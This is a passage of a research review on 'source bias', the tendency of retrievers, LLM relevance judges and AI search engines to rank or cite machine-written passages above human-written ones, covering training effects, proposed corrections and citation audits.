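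The theorem also implies that retrievers with better language models should rank passages more accurately and have more source bias. Wang and colleagues tested the accuracy prediction by attaching BERT's word-guessing layer to each trained retriever. Except for Contriever, the retrievers that guessed words better tended to rank passages better. This would help explain why more accurate models showed more bias on the *Cocktail* benchmark. However, relevance training could also increase both accuracy and bias, with no role for predictability.

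### Retrievers before and after relevance training

The earlier studies tested only retrievers already trained on labelled search data, so they couldn't show the effect of that training. Xion and Nejdl, in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compare retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages labelled as relevant. They use the same Llama 2 rewrites of SciFact and NQ320K as Dai and colleagues. The table gives Relative Δ for the top-ranked result.

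| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9% | −25.5% | +17.7% | −22.6% |
| E5 | −117.2% | −37.7% | +51.0% | −17.2% |
| AugTriever, Hybrid-TQGen+ | −11.3% | −75.9% | −95.6% | +7.4% |
| AugTriever, Hybrid-All | +8.4% | −71.4% | −91.3% | −5.3% |

Contriever favored human passages in both collections when trained only on unlabelled text, but favored machine passages after further training on MS MARCO. Before the MS MARCO training, a relevant human passage ranked first for 83 SciFact claims and a relevant machine passage for 68. Afterward, a relevant human passage ranked first for 72 claims and a relevant machine passage for 93.

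The other retrievers had no consistent preference before training. E5, for example, strongly favored machine text on SciFact and human text on NQ320K. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the underlying language model supplies the bias. The gradient theorem could still apply if its first condition holds only after relevance training, when queries and relevant passages have similar vectors, but it would then describe an effect of that training rather than an inherited bias.

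Training on MS MARCO seems to move retrievers toward a moderate preference for machine text, even when they start with an extreme one. Seven of the eight results favored machine text after training, but three of the eight had moved toward human text, including E5's on SciFact. Xion and Nejdl's conclusion that this training consistently shifts rankings toward machine text is therefore a little too strong.

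The AugTriever results deserve less weight because training made the retrievers much less accurate. Hybrid-TQGen+ put a relevant SciFact passage first for 46% of claims before training but only 10% afterward. Its bias score of −75.9% therefore rests on just 29 claims, 20 with a machine passage first and nine with a human one. Contriever is the clearest case, since training made it more accurate and more biased toward machine text.

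### Training on other passages

To test whether any labelled data would have the same effect, Xion and Nejdl trained the four retrievers without relevance training on each collection's own human passages. On SciFact, three of the four then favored machine text and one favored human text. On NQ320K, all four favored human text, with values from +32.6% to +96.4%. Human relevance labels therefore don't always produce a preference for machine text.

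The retrievers may have learned a human style from NQ320K, or they may have learned only its particular passages. The dataset's full training set has 307,373 question–passage pairs but only 109,739 passages, so many test questions probably concern passages that also appear in training. A retriever trained on the human version of a passage might recognize that version more easily than Llama 2's rewrite.

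When the four retrievers trained on Llama 2's versions of the passages instead, they favored machine text in seven of eight cases. Contriever's result on NQ320K went from +96.4% after training on human text to −49.7% after training on machine text. The questions and facts were the same, so the wording of the training passages must have caused most of the difference.

Xion and Nejdl then tested the perplexity explanation by measuring perplexity with the retrievers themselves. They attached BERT's word-guessing layer to each retriever, as Wang and colleagues had done, and compared each human passage with its machine version. If retrievers favor predictable text, the version with lower perplexity should usually score higher. For Contriever on SciFact, it did so in 42.2% of pairs before MS MARCO training and 46.1% after, both below the 50% expected by chance. E5's rates were also near or below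 chance.

This is evidence against the perplexity explanation, but the probe may not measure predictability well. Its word-guessing layer was trained with the original BERT, before the encoder was trained to match queries with passages. Contriever was also the exception in Wang and colleagues' test of the same technique, so the probe may work especially poorly on it.

### Thirteen retrievers and three kinds of training

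Huang and colleagues compared 13 retrievers on 14 of the Cocktail collections. Their measure, ΔNDSR, is the human share of the weighted top places minus the machine share:

$$\mathrm{NDSR}_c@k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb 1[\mathrm{source}(d_i)=c]\,w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

$$\Delta\mathrm{NDSR}@k=\mathrm{NDSR}_{\mathrm{human}}@k-\mathrm{NDSR}_{\mathrm{machine}}@k$$

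The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the passage at rank *i* comes from source *c* and 0 otherwise. If machine passages rank first, second and fourth in the top five, their weighted share is 70% and ΔNDSR is −0.40. ΔNDSR ranges from −1 (all machine text) to +1 (all human text).

The retrievers fall into three groups by how they were trained. Five were trained mainly on labelled search data. Another five are general-purpose embedding models trained on a mix of tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The last three were trained without labels, for example by treating neighboring pieces of a document as a matching pair.

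| Training | Retrievers | Retriever–collection pairs favoring machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled search data | 5 | 70 of 70 |
| Mixed tasks | 5 | 29 of 70 |
| No labels | 3 | 16 of 42 |

The retrievers with mixed training are divided. GTE favored machine text on 13 of the 14 collections, perhaps because its training included search data. But the final version of E5 favored human text on 10 collections, even though its training also included search data from MS MARCO. Training on other tasks may offset the effect of search labels.

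These groups differ in more than their labels, so Huang and colleagues also trained the three unlabelled retrievers on MS MARCO, using the same procedure for each. The number of retriever–collection pairs that favored machine text rose from 16 of 42 to 38. On MS MARCO itself, Contriever's ΔNDSR fell from +0.280 to +0.012, so human text's share of the weighted places fell from 64% to just over 50%.

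As in Xion and Nejdl's experiment, the direction of the change varied. ΔNDSR moved toward machine text in 34 of the 42 pairs and toward human text in the other eight. In all eight, the retriever favored machine text both before and after training, but less strongly after.

### What relevant passages have in common

Labels on human-written passages could teach a retriever to favor machine text if the passages labelled relevant resemble machine text. Huang and colleagues compared the MS MARCO passages that people had labelled relevant with the rest of the collection. They measured perplexity with Llama 3 and word rarity with inverse document frequency (IDF), which is higher for words that appear in fewer passages. The relevant passages had lower perplexity and slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differed from human originals in the same two ways.

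The differences are small. Average perplexity was 0.21 standard deviations lower for relevant passages than for other passages, and 0.27 lower for machine text than for human text. If perplexity followed bell curves of equal width for relevant and other passages, a random relevant passage would be more predictable than a random other passage about 56% of the time. The differences in word rarity were even smaller, at 0.05 and 0.15 standard deviations.

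Huang and colleagues suggest that relevant passages tend to come from edited, answer-like text, while the rest of a collection is more varied and less polished. That is plausible, but the rest also includes relevant passages that nobody labelled. So the comparison describes the pool that developers draw irrelevant examples from, not the exact examples that any of these retrievers trained on.

The scores of the five label-trained retrievers were only weakly correlated with perplexity and word rarity. Across about 57.6 million query–passage pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.033 to −0.021 for perplexity and from 0.003 to 0.012 for word rarity. Even the strongest, −0.033, accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

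This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' correlations below −0.8. Most variation in scores comes from whether a passage is about the right subject, and their experiment held the subject constant and apparently compared averages. Source bias also concerns two versions of the same passage, so a very small advantage can decide which ranks first. The weak correlations are therefore compatible with an effect of perplexity, but they are hardly evidence that it is the main cause.

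Relevant passages could also resemble machine text in ways other than perplexity and word rarity. To look for a broader similarity, Huang and colleagues compared directions among the retrievers' vectors. They subtracted the vector of each human passage from that of its machine version and averaged the differences to get the direction in which rewriting typically moves a passage. They did the same with relevant and irrelevant passages, taking the irrelevant ones from BM25's top ten results so that the subjects would be similar.

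On most collections, the two average directions were more alike than expected by chance. Their cosine similarity was above 0.108, while that of two random vectors with 768 numbers falls between −0.108 and +0.108 about 99.7% of the time. For the retriever DRAGON, the similarity was also significant in a test that randomly swapped which version of a passage was labeled human.

Rewriting therefore tends to move a passage toward where relevant passages lie, though individual passages vary a lot, and one in a fact-checking collection moved partly in the opposite direction. This tendency doesn't prove that the retriever responds to style alone, because a rewrite could also make a passage clearer or more like an answer.

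### How contrastive training can reward style

Huang and colleagues explain mathematically how contrastive training could teach a retriever such a shortcut. The argument has four steps:

1. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible scoring function, the best possible score for passage *d* and query *q* is

$$s^*(q,d)=\log p_{+}(d\mid q)-\log p_{-}(d\mid q)+C(q)$$

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities of meeting the passage as a relevant or an irrelevant example, and *C* depends only on the query.

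2. Describe the passage by its meaning *M* and its surface features *A*, such as fluency. The score then splits into two parts:

$$s^*=\log\frac{p_{+}(M\mid q)}{p_{-}(M\mid q)}+\log\frac{p_{+}(A\mid q,M)}{p_{-}(A\mid q,M)}+C(q)$$

3. If relevant and irrelevant passages with the same meaning are equally fluent on average and in every other respect, the second part is zero. If their surface features differ, the best score has to take those features into account.

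4. A machine rewrite that keeps *M* but changes *A* toward what is typical of relevant passages therefore gets a higher score.

Suppose that among passages with the same meaning, 60% of the relevant examples are fluent and 40% of the irrelevant ones are. A fluent passage's score then rises by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and a clumsy one's falls by the same amount. Rewriting a clumsy passage fluently raises its score by about 0.81 without adding any information. If the two versions differ in no other way, the fluent one always ranks first.

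In this example, favoring fluent passages is correct by the standard of the retriever's training, because fluency helps predict which passages people labelled relevant. It becomes a mistake when someone uses a model to write an equally fluent passage that is no more useful than a less fluent one.

The argument shows that training can have this effect. Its main condition concerns surface differences among passages with the same meaning, but the measurements compare passages with different meanings, so they don't quite establish it. Changing the training data is a more direct test.

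### Changing the irrelevant examples

Huang and colleagues trained BERT-based retrievers on MS MARCO several times, changing only where the irrelevant passages came from. If every irrelevant passage is a relevant answer to some other question, the relevant and irrelevant passages should have the same style, so the retriever shouldn't learn to favor one style. Developers usually add "hard" negatives, passages from the wider collection that look relevant to the query. According to the training account, adding them should bring back the difference in style.

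| Source of the irrelevant passages | Average ΔNDSR | Search quality (NDCG@5) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to other questions in the same batch | −0.02 | 0.475 |
| Answers to other questions that BM25 ranks highest for this one | −0.02 | 0.478 |
| Answers from the batch plus hard negatives | −0.10 | 0.493 |
| Hard negatives only | −0.11 | 0.487 |

The results closely match the prediction. In the second row, the irrelevant passages also resemble the query but still come from relevant answers. The bias in that row is low, which suggests that the difference in style matters rather than the difficulty of the examples. This experiment is the strongest evidence for the training account because the model and the labelled relevant passages stay the same.

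Training on balanced examples reduces the preference for machine text less than the averages suggest, because preferences for human text on some collections cancel out preferences for machine text on others. When Huang and colleagues measured the size of each preference regardless of direction and repeated the training with three random seeds, balanced examples reduced the average size by 38 to 53%, compared with roughly three-quarters in the table. Search quality also fell by about 4%.

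The choice of irrelevant examples might also explain conflicting results on Natural Questions, the question set behind NQ320K. Xion and Nejdl found that training on it made retrievers favor human text. But Huang and colleagues tested a publicly available retriever trained only on Natural Questions, and it favored machine text on all 14 collections, with an average ΔNDSR of −0.263. That retriever follows the design of Karpukhin and colleagues, who added hard negatives from BM25, while Xion and Nejdl describe no hard negatives. A lack of hard negatives could explain why Xion and Nejdl's training didn't create a preference for machine text, but it probably doesn't explain why their retrievers favored human text so strongly.

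### Correcting a retriever after training

Retraining is expensive, so both Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues also propose corrections for existing retrievers. Wang and colleagues' method, Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each score:

$$\tilde R_{q,d}=\hat R_{q,d}-\hat\beta_2P_d$$

Because β̂₂ is usually negative, this lowers the scores of predictable passages relative to less predictable ones. Wang and colleagues estimated β̂₂ from 128 web-search examples and applied it to the top ten results in all three collections. The table averages their results for six retrievers over the top three places.

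| Collection | Relative Δ, before | Relative Δ, after | NDCG@3, before | NDCG@3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | −28.5% | +6.6% | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| COVID-19 research | −54.1% | −24.2% | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| Scientific papers | −8.4% | +19.0% | 12.8 | 12.3 |

The correction worked well for web search and halved the bias in searches of COVID-19 research. For scientific papers, it replaced a small preference for machine text with a larger one for human text. Search quality fell slightly on average, but BERT's NDCG@3 on COVID-19 research dropped from 53.7 to 45.9.

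The success of CDC only weakly supports Wang and colleagues' explanation, although they cite it as evidence. In the ratio above, β̂₂ is the whole difference in scores divided by the difference in perplexity. Subtracting β̂₂*P*_d therefore cancels the average difference in the examples used to estimate it, even if that difference comes entirely from length. The subtraction also penalizes people who write predictably.

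Huang and colleagues instead remove the part of each passage's vector that lies along the average direction from human to machine text. If *v* is the passage's vector and *n* is that direction, scaled to a length of 1, the corrected vector is

$$v'=v-\langle v,n\rangle n$$

where ⟨*v*, *n*⟩ is the inner product. They estimated *n* for each collection from passage pairs in the others. Averaged over the 14 collections, the remaining bias ranged from 13% of the original for ANCE to 68% for DRAGON. When they repeated the procedure with passages by Qwen3-32B on five collections, the bias shrank in 23 of 25 cases. In a version that estimated *n* from each collection's own pairs, average NDCG@5 fell by no more than 0.003.

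In a direct comparison on five collections, this method left 51% of the original bias and CDC left 65%. Most of that advantage came from ANCE, where this method left 14% and CDC left 83%. For DRAGON, RetroMAE and TAS-B, the two methods were within two percentage points of each other.

Whether to use these corrections depends on the search engine's purpose. Wang and colleagues point out that readers may benefit from a more coherent rewrite, but human authors need readers if they are to keep writing. Their method lets the operator choose how strongly to favor human text, but it can't measure which version is more useful.

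### Learning a machine preference from human text

MS MARCO dates from 2016, before language models could produce much of the text on the web. Retrievers trained on its labels therefore learned to favor some human-written passages over others, and that preference later carried over to machine text. A retriever can come to prefer machine text in general without recognizing that a machine wrote it or having seen any text by the model it favors.

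If this account is right, the preference should extend to text by many different models. Wang and colleagues tested the same six retrievers on SciFact rewrites by four models from three developers. Before any correction, the average Relative Δ over the top three places was −14% for Llama 2, −11% for GPT-3.5, −7% for Mistral and −4% for GPT-4. The differences between generators may be due to chance because SciFact is small, but 22 of the 24 individual results favored machine text.

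Language models could acquire a general preference for machine-written text in a similar way, since their training often rewards answers that people rate highly. They might then choose machine-written product descriptions, whichever model wrote them, because those descriptions share features with highly rated answers. But retrieval experiments can't test this explanation, and the people in Laurito and colleagues' study mostly preferred the sellers' descriptions.

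A retriever could also learn to favor one particular generator. Contriever developed its strong preference for Llama 2's passages by training on passages Llama 2 had written, which is the closest a retriever comes to favoring its own family's text. But Xion and Nejdl tested it only on Llama 2's rewrites, so it may have learned to favor either Llama 2's wording or machine wording in general. Testing it on another model's rewrites of the same passages would help distinguish the two.

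## Answering systems and AI search engines

A retriever only chooses which passages to show. In an answering system, such as ChatGPT's web search or Google's AI Overviews, a language model then reads the passages and writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A preference for machine-written text could cause such a system to give wrong answers, or the preference could disappear because answering questions depends on facts rather than style.

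### Rating a passage and answering from it

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, took 1,000 human-written passages from each of two question sets, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B each rewrote every passage without changing the information. Both models then rated all three versions from 1 to 5 in two ways. In one, they were given only the passage and rated its quality, considering writing style and factuality. In the other, they were also given the question and rated how suitable the passage was for answering it. The table shows how many points higher each model rated the rewrites than the human originals.

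| Judge and question set | Quality, GPT-3.5's text | Quality, Llama 2's text | Suitability, GPT-3.5's text | Suitability, Llama 2's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | +0.13 | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.09 |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | +0.21 | +0.24 | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Llama 2, MS MARCO | +0.32 | +0.37 | +0.16 | +0.23 |

GPT-3.5 rated the quality of Llama 2's rewrites above that of its own, although Chen, Jin and colleagues describe the quality ratings as self-preference. The same subtraction as in the crossed choice experiments puts the models' extra preference for their own text at about −0.01 points for quality and +0.05 for suitability. Nearly all of the preference was therefore for machine text in general.

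Asking GPT-3.5 about suitability mostly removed its preference, presumably because the question gave it something other than style to judge. A small preference may remain on Natural Questions, since the gap of 0.09 is about the smallest that a test with 1,000 passages could detect. Llama 2's preference shrank on MS MARCO but more than doubled on Natural Questions, so the "not biased" in the paper's title is too strong. The human passages from Natural Questions were all exactly 100 words long, so awkward cuts may explain part of the preference, as they may in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

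In the second test, each model answered a question from two passages, one written by a human and one by the model itself, which it saw in both orders. One passage contained the correct answer and the other a plausible false one, so the reply showed which passage the model had used. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 followed the human passage 70% of the time when that passage was correct, and its own passage 71% of the time when its own was correct. Averaged over both cases to remove the effect of correctness, GPT-3.5 followed its own passage 50.3% of the time. The figure was 49.8 to 50.3% for the other three combinations of model and question set. This is the best evidence in the paper that the preference can disappear when a model has to use the text.

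The models were less neutral when both passages gave false answers. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 chose its own passage over Llama 2's 63% of the time, and Llama 2 chose its own over GPT-3.5's 68% of the time. On MS MARCO, the rates were only 53% and 54%. A preference shared by both models can't explain why each favored its own passages. But each model had also made up its own false answers, which it may have judged more plausible than the other's.

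GPT-3.5 also favored passages that a model had written from scratch to answer the question, choosing them 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. Llama 2 chose them 38% and 57% of the time. These figures rest on only 100 passages per question set, but they may help explain why Tan and colleagues found such a strong preference for machine text, since their generators also wrote a passage for each question. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Align Documents to Questions* that models often favor fluent but invented text over accurate but disorganized retrieved text. GPT-3.5 may therefore have favored the machine-written passages partly because they were direct, which a human writer's passages could also be.

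### What relevance scores can rule out

Rating suitability is close to judging relevance, a task search companies increasingly give to language models. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) used 4,000 query-passage pairs, split equally among four levels of human-judged relevance. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated both versions on the same four-level scale. The rewrites didn't score higher overall, and slightly more of them than of the originals received lower ratings.

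This is evidence against a strong preference for machine text, and also against a strong family effect, since both models are versions of Gemini. But a difference too small to change most scores could still decide forced choices. Suppose the judge's underlying opinion of a rewrite is higher than its opinion of the original by δ levels on average, and that this difference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of τ. If the differences follow a bell curve, the judge would choose the rewrite with probability

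$$P(\text{rewrite})=\Phi(\delta/\tau)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If τ is 0.2 levels, a δ of only 0.035 gives 57%, the same as machine text's share of the correct first places on the *Cocktail* benchmark. With 4,000 passages in each set, an average difference below about 0.05 levels would be hard to tell from chance. By contrast, a preference as strong as the 89% for GPT-4's product descriptions would need a δ of about 0.25, which should have been easy to see. The rewrites may also have lost relevant details, which could have offset a preference for their style.

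Balog and colleagues found that language models favor one another's rankings. For one set of queries, a ranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747 under human labels, and an ideal ranking built from those labels scored 0.892. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, the scores were 0.947 and 0.864, respectively. It also scored a ranking by T5, an older Google model, above the ideal one. All the rankings used the original passages, so the models must have agreed about which passages were relevant rather than favored machine prose.

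### Whether machine wording helps a model answer

If machine prose is easier for models to use, they should answer more accurately from it. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,391 factual questions. Each question came with five Wikipedia articles, at least one of which contained the answer. Four models answered from the original articles and from 13 altered versions, including paraphrases and summaries by Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also measured *answer retention*, the share of articles containing the answer that still supported it after the change. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

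| Version | Answer retention | Qwen 3.5 9B correct | Gemma 3 12B correct | Mistral Nemo 12B correct | Llama 3.1 8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 98.6 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemma's paraphrases | 98.9 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| Llama's paraphrases | 99.2 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| Gemma's summaries | 97.8 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 77.9 | 78.7 |
| Llama's summaries | 94.4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 70.6 |
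| Originals with half the words deleted | 98.5 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 77.6 |
| Keyword-matched snippets | 52.8 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 60.3 | 58.9 |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference for three of the four models. Even deleting half the words, which left the text incoherent, lowered their scores by only 2 to 4 points. Their scores fell much more when the text lost the answer. Mistral Nemo did better with several of the altered versions, but these included the incoherent text, so machine authorship probably isn't the reason.

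The models didn't benefit from their own family's wording either. A larger Gemma and a larger Llama each did the same four kinds of rewriting, so the Gemma and Llama readers can be compared on both families' text. On average, their accuracy was between 2.9 points lower and 0.9 points higher with their own family's rewrites than with the other family's. The largest difference came from the summaries, where the Llama reader did 8 points better with Gemma's, which kept the answer more often.

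These results give little support to the idea that models communicate more effectively with other models, at least for simple factual questions. But they don't measure preference directly, because each model read five articles in the same form, so the human and machine versions of an article never appeared together. Ross and colleagues also used a single language model to judge both answer retention and accuracy, and their four reader models were all small.

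### Rules that different engines share

Website owners care less about accuracy than about whether an engine cites them. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, built answering engines on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Each engine received a query with five web pages, mostly from a 2022 crawl of the web, and wrote an answer with citations. A page's visibility depended on how much of the answer cited it and how early. The researchers used Gemini models to turn these results into rules:

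1. For each query, a model compared the two pages with the largest difference in visibility and explained why the engine had probably preferred the winner.
2. It condensed the explanation into general rules, such as using clear headings.
3. A second model merged similar rules from thousands of queries.
4. That model then removed anything that referred to a particular query.

The researchers labelled the final rules with keywords, such as "neutral tone" and "conclusion first", and compared the engines' keyword sets *A* and *B* with the Jaccard index:

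$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

In the published lists, the Gemini and GPT engines share 15 of the 19 keywords that apply to either, or 79%. The Claude engine shares 16 of 19 with each of them, or 84%. With so few keywords, the percentages are sensitive to labelling. For example, the GPT engine's list omits conciseness, although its rule on clear language includes concise wording without filler. Adding that keyword would raise its overlap with the Gemini engine to 84%.

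The method may also have made the engines look more alike, because Gemini models explained the choices of all three and their prompt suggested reasons such as completeness, structure and conciseness. Even so, the Gemini engine's rules for research questions and shopping queries overlapped by only 35%. The subject seems to have mattered more than the engine. Żatuchin puts the gain from using an engine's own rules, rather than another's, at 1 to 8%.

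Shared rules are only indirect evidence that engines prefer machine-written text. They come from comparing web pages, most of which predate ChatGPT. A person can also put the conclusion first or keep a neutral tone without a model's help. But if models tend to write this way by default, engines that prefer these traits in human pages could also favor machine text, as appears to have happened with retrievers.

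The study's rewriting tests come closer to the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote one of the five pages using each of nine older techniques, such as adding statistics or quotations. In the Gemini engine, the rewritten page's share of the answer rose in 26 of 27 combinations of technique and query set, often by only a few points. Even opposite instructions helped. For research questions, adding technical terms raised the share from 20.1% to 23.2%, and simplifying the language raised it to 21.9%. Machine rewriting may therefore help whatever the instruction, though it may do so by removing clutter or adding content. In an example from Wu and colleagues, their own system took a page that introduced speech topics on euthanasia and turned its opening into a summary of the arguments for and against euthanasia. Like the retrieval benchmarks, the tests include no human rewrites for comparison.

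When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote a page using the extracted rules, the page's share for research questions rose by 23 points in the Gemini engine, 15 in the GPT engine and 10 in the Claude engine. That order fits a preference for text from an engine's own model family, but the Gemini engine may respond more to any rewriting. Testing this would require having GPT and Claude rewrite the same pages.

### Machine-written pages among real citations

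Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, submitted 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to four public services. They retrieved the text of 19,154 cited pages, and a detector classified about 16% as machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These four shares are probably too low, because their totals include pages whose text the researchers couldn't retrieve.

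These figures show that the services cite machine-written pages, not that they prefer them. Copilot's share would suggest a preference if 10% of the suitable pages were machine-written, but the opposite if 40% were. Measuring a preference requires comparing the cited pages with others the service could have cited for the same query but didn't.

Detector errors make the comparison harder. In a test on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, the detector missed 31.4%. If it missed the same share of machine-written pages among those cited and never flagged human text, the true share of machine-written pages would be 0.16/0.686, or about 23%. If the error rate were the same for cited and uncited pages, the direction of any difference between them would not change. But if services tend to cite carefully edited pages, and editing makes machine text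 harder to detect, the detector would understate any preference for machine text.

Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, used a comparison set to study Google's AI Overviews on queries about high-stakes subjects such as health and money. Google cited machine-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for search rank. This is the most direct evidence of a preference in a deployed system. One of the researchers, Jonathan Gillham, founded a company that sells AI-text detection, so the result needs independent replication.

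Most of the difference also came from cited pages that weren't in the search results, and these are hard to compare fairly. Suppose the results contain 100 human pages and 10 machine pages, and Google cites 10% of each. It also cites ten pages from elsewhere, eight human and two machine. If those ten are added to the count, Google has cited 18 of 108 human pages (17%) and 3 of 12 machine pages (25%). This gap doesn't establish a preference, because the count leaves out the pages from elsewhere that Google didn't cite. Citations from outside the results are common. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cite don't appear in the first page of results shown with them.

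The kinds of sites a service cites can also affect how much machine-written text it cites. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), blogs and company pages accounted for half of 761,495 citations by search-connected models. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that, for medical questions, AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often than ordinary Google results did, and government and academic health sites less often. If commercial publishers use more machine-written text, a service that cites them more often will also cite more of that text, even if the writing itself has no effect on which pages it selects.

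Citations also depend on what the retriever finds. A retriever with source bias could supply mostly machine-written text to a model that has no preference for it. Even services from one company can draw on very different sources. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of 11,500 queries in which the sources of Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini had an average Jaccard similarity below 0.2. A difference in the machine-written share of their citations is therefore weak evidence about the preferences of the models that write the answers.

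An experiment with a fixed set of pages would avoid most of these problems. *CITECHOICE* (2026) uses this design to study how a document's presentation changes its share of citations. The answering model receives saved copies of web pages and a general instruction to answer and cite, without being told about a comparison. If several models faithfully rewrote the pages, and engines from several developers were each tested on all the rewrites, the experiment would test for both a general preference for machine-written text and a preference for text from the same model family.
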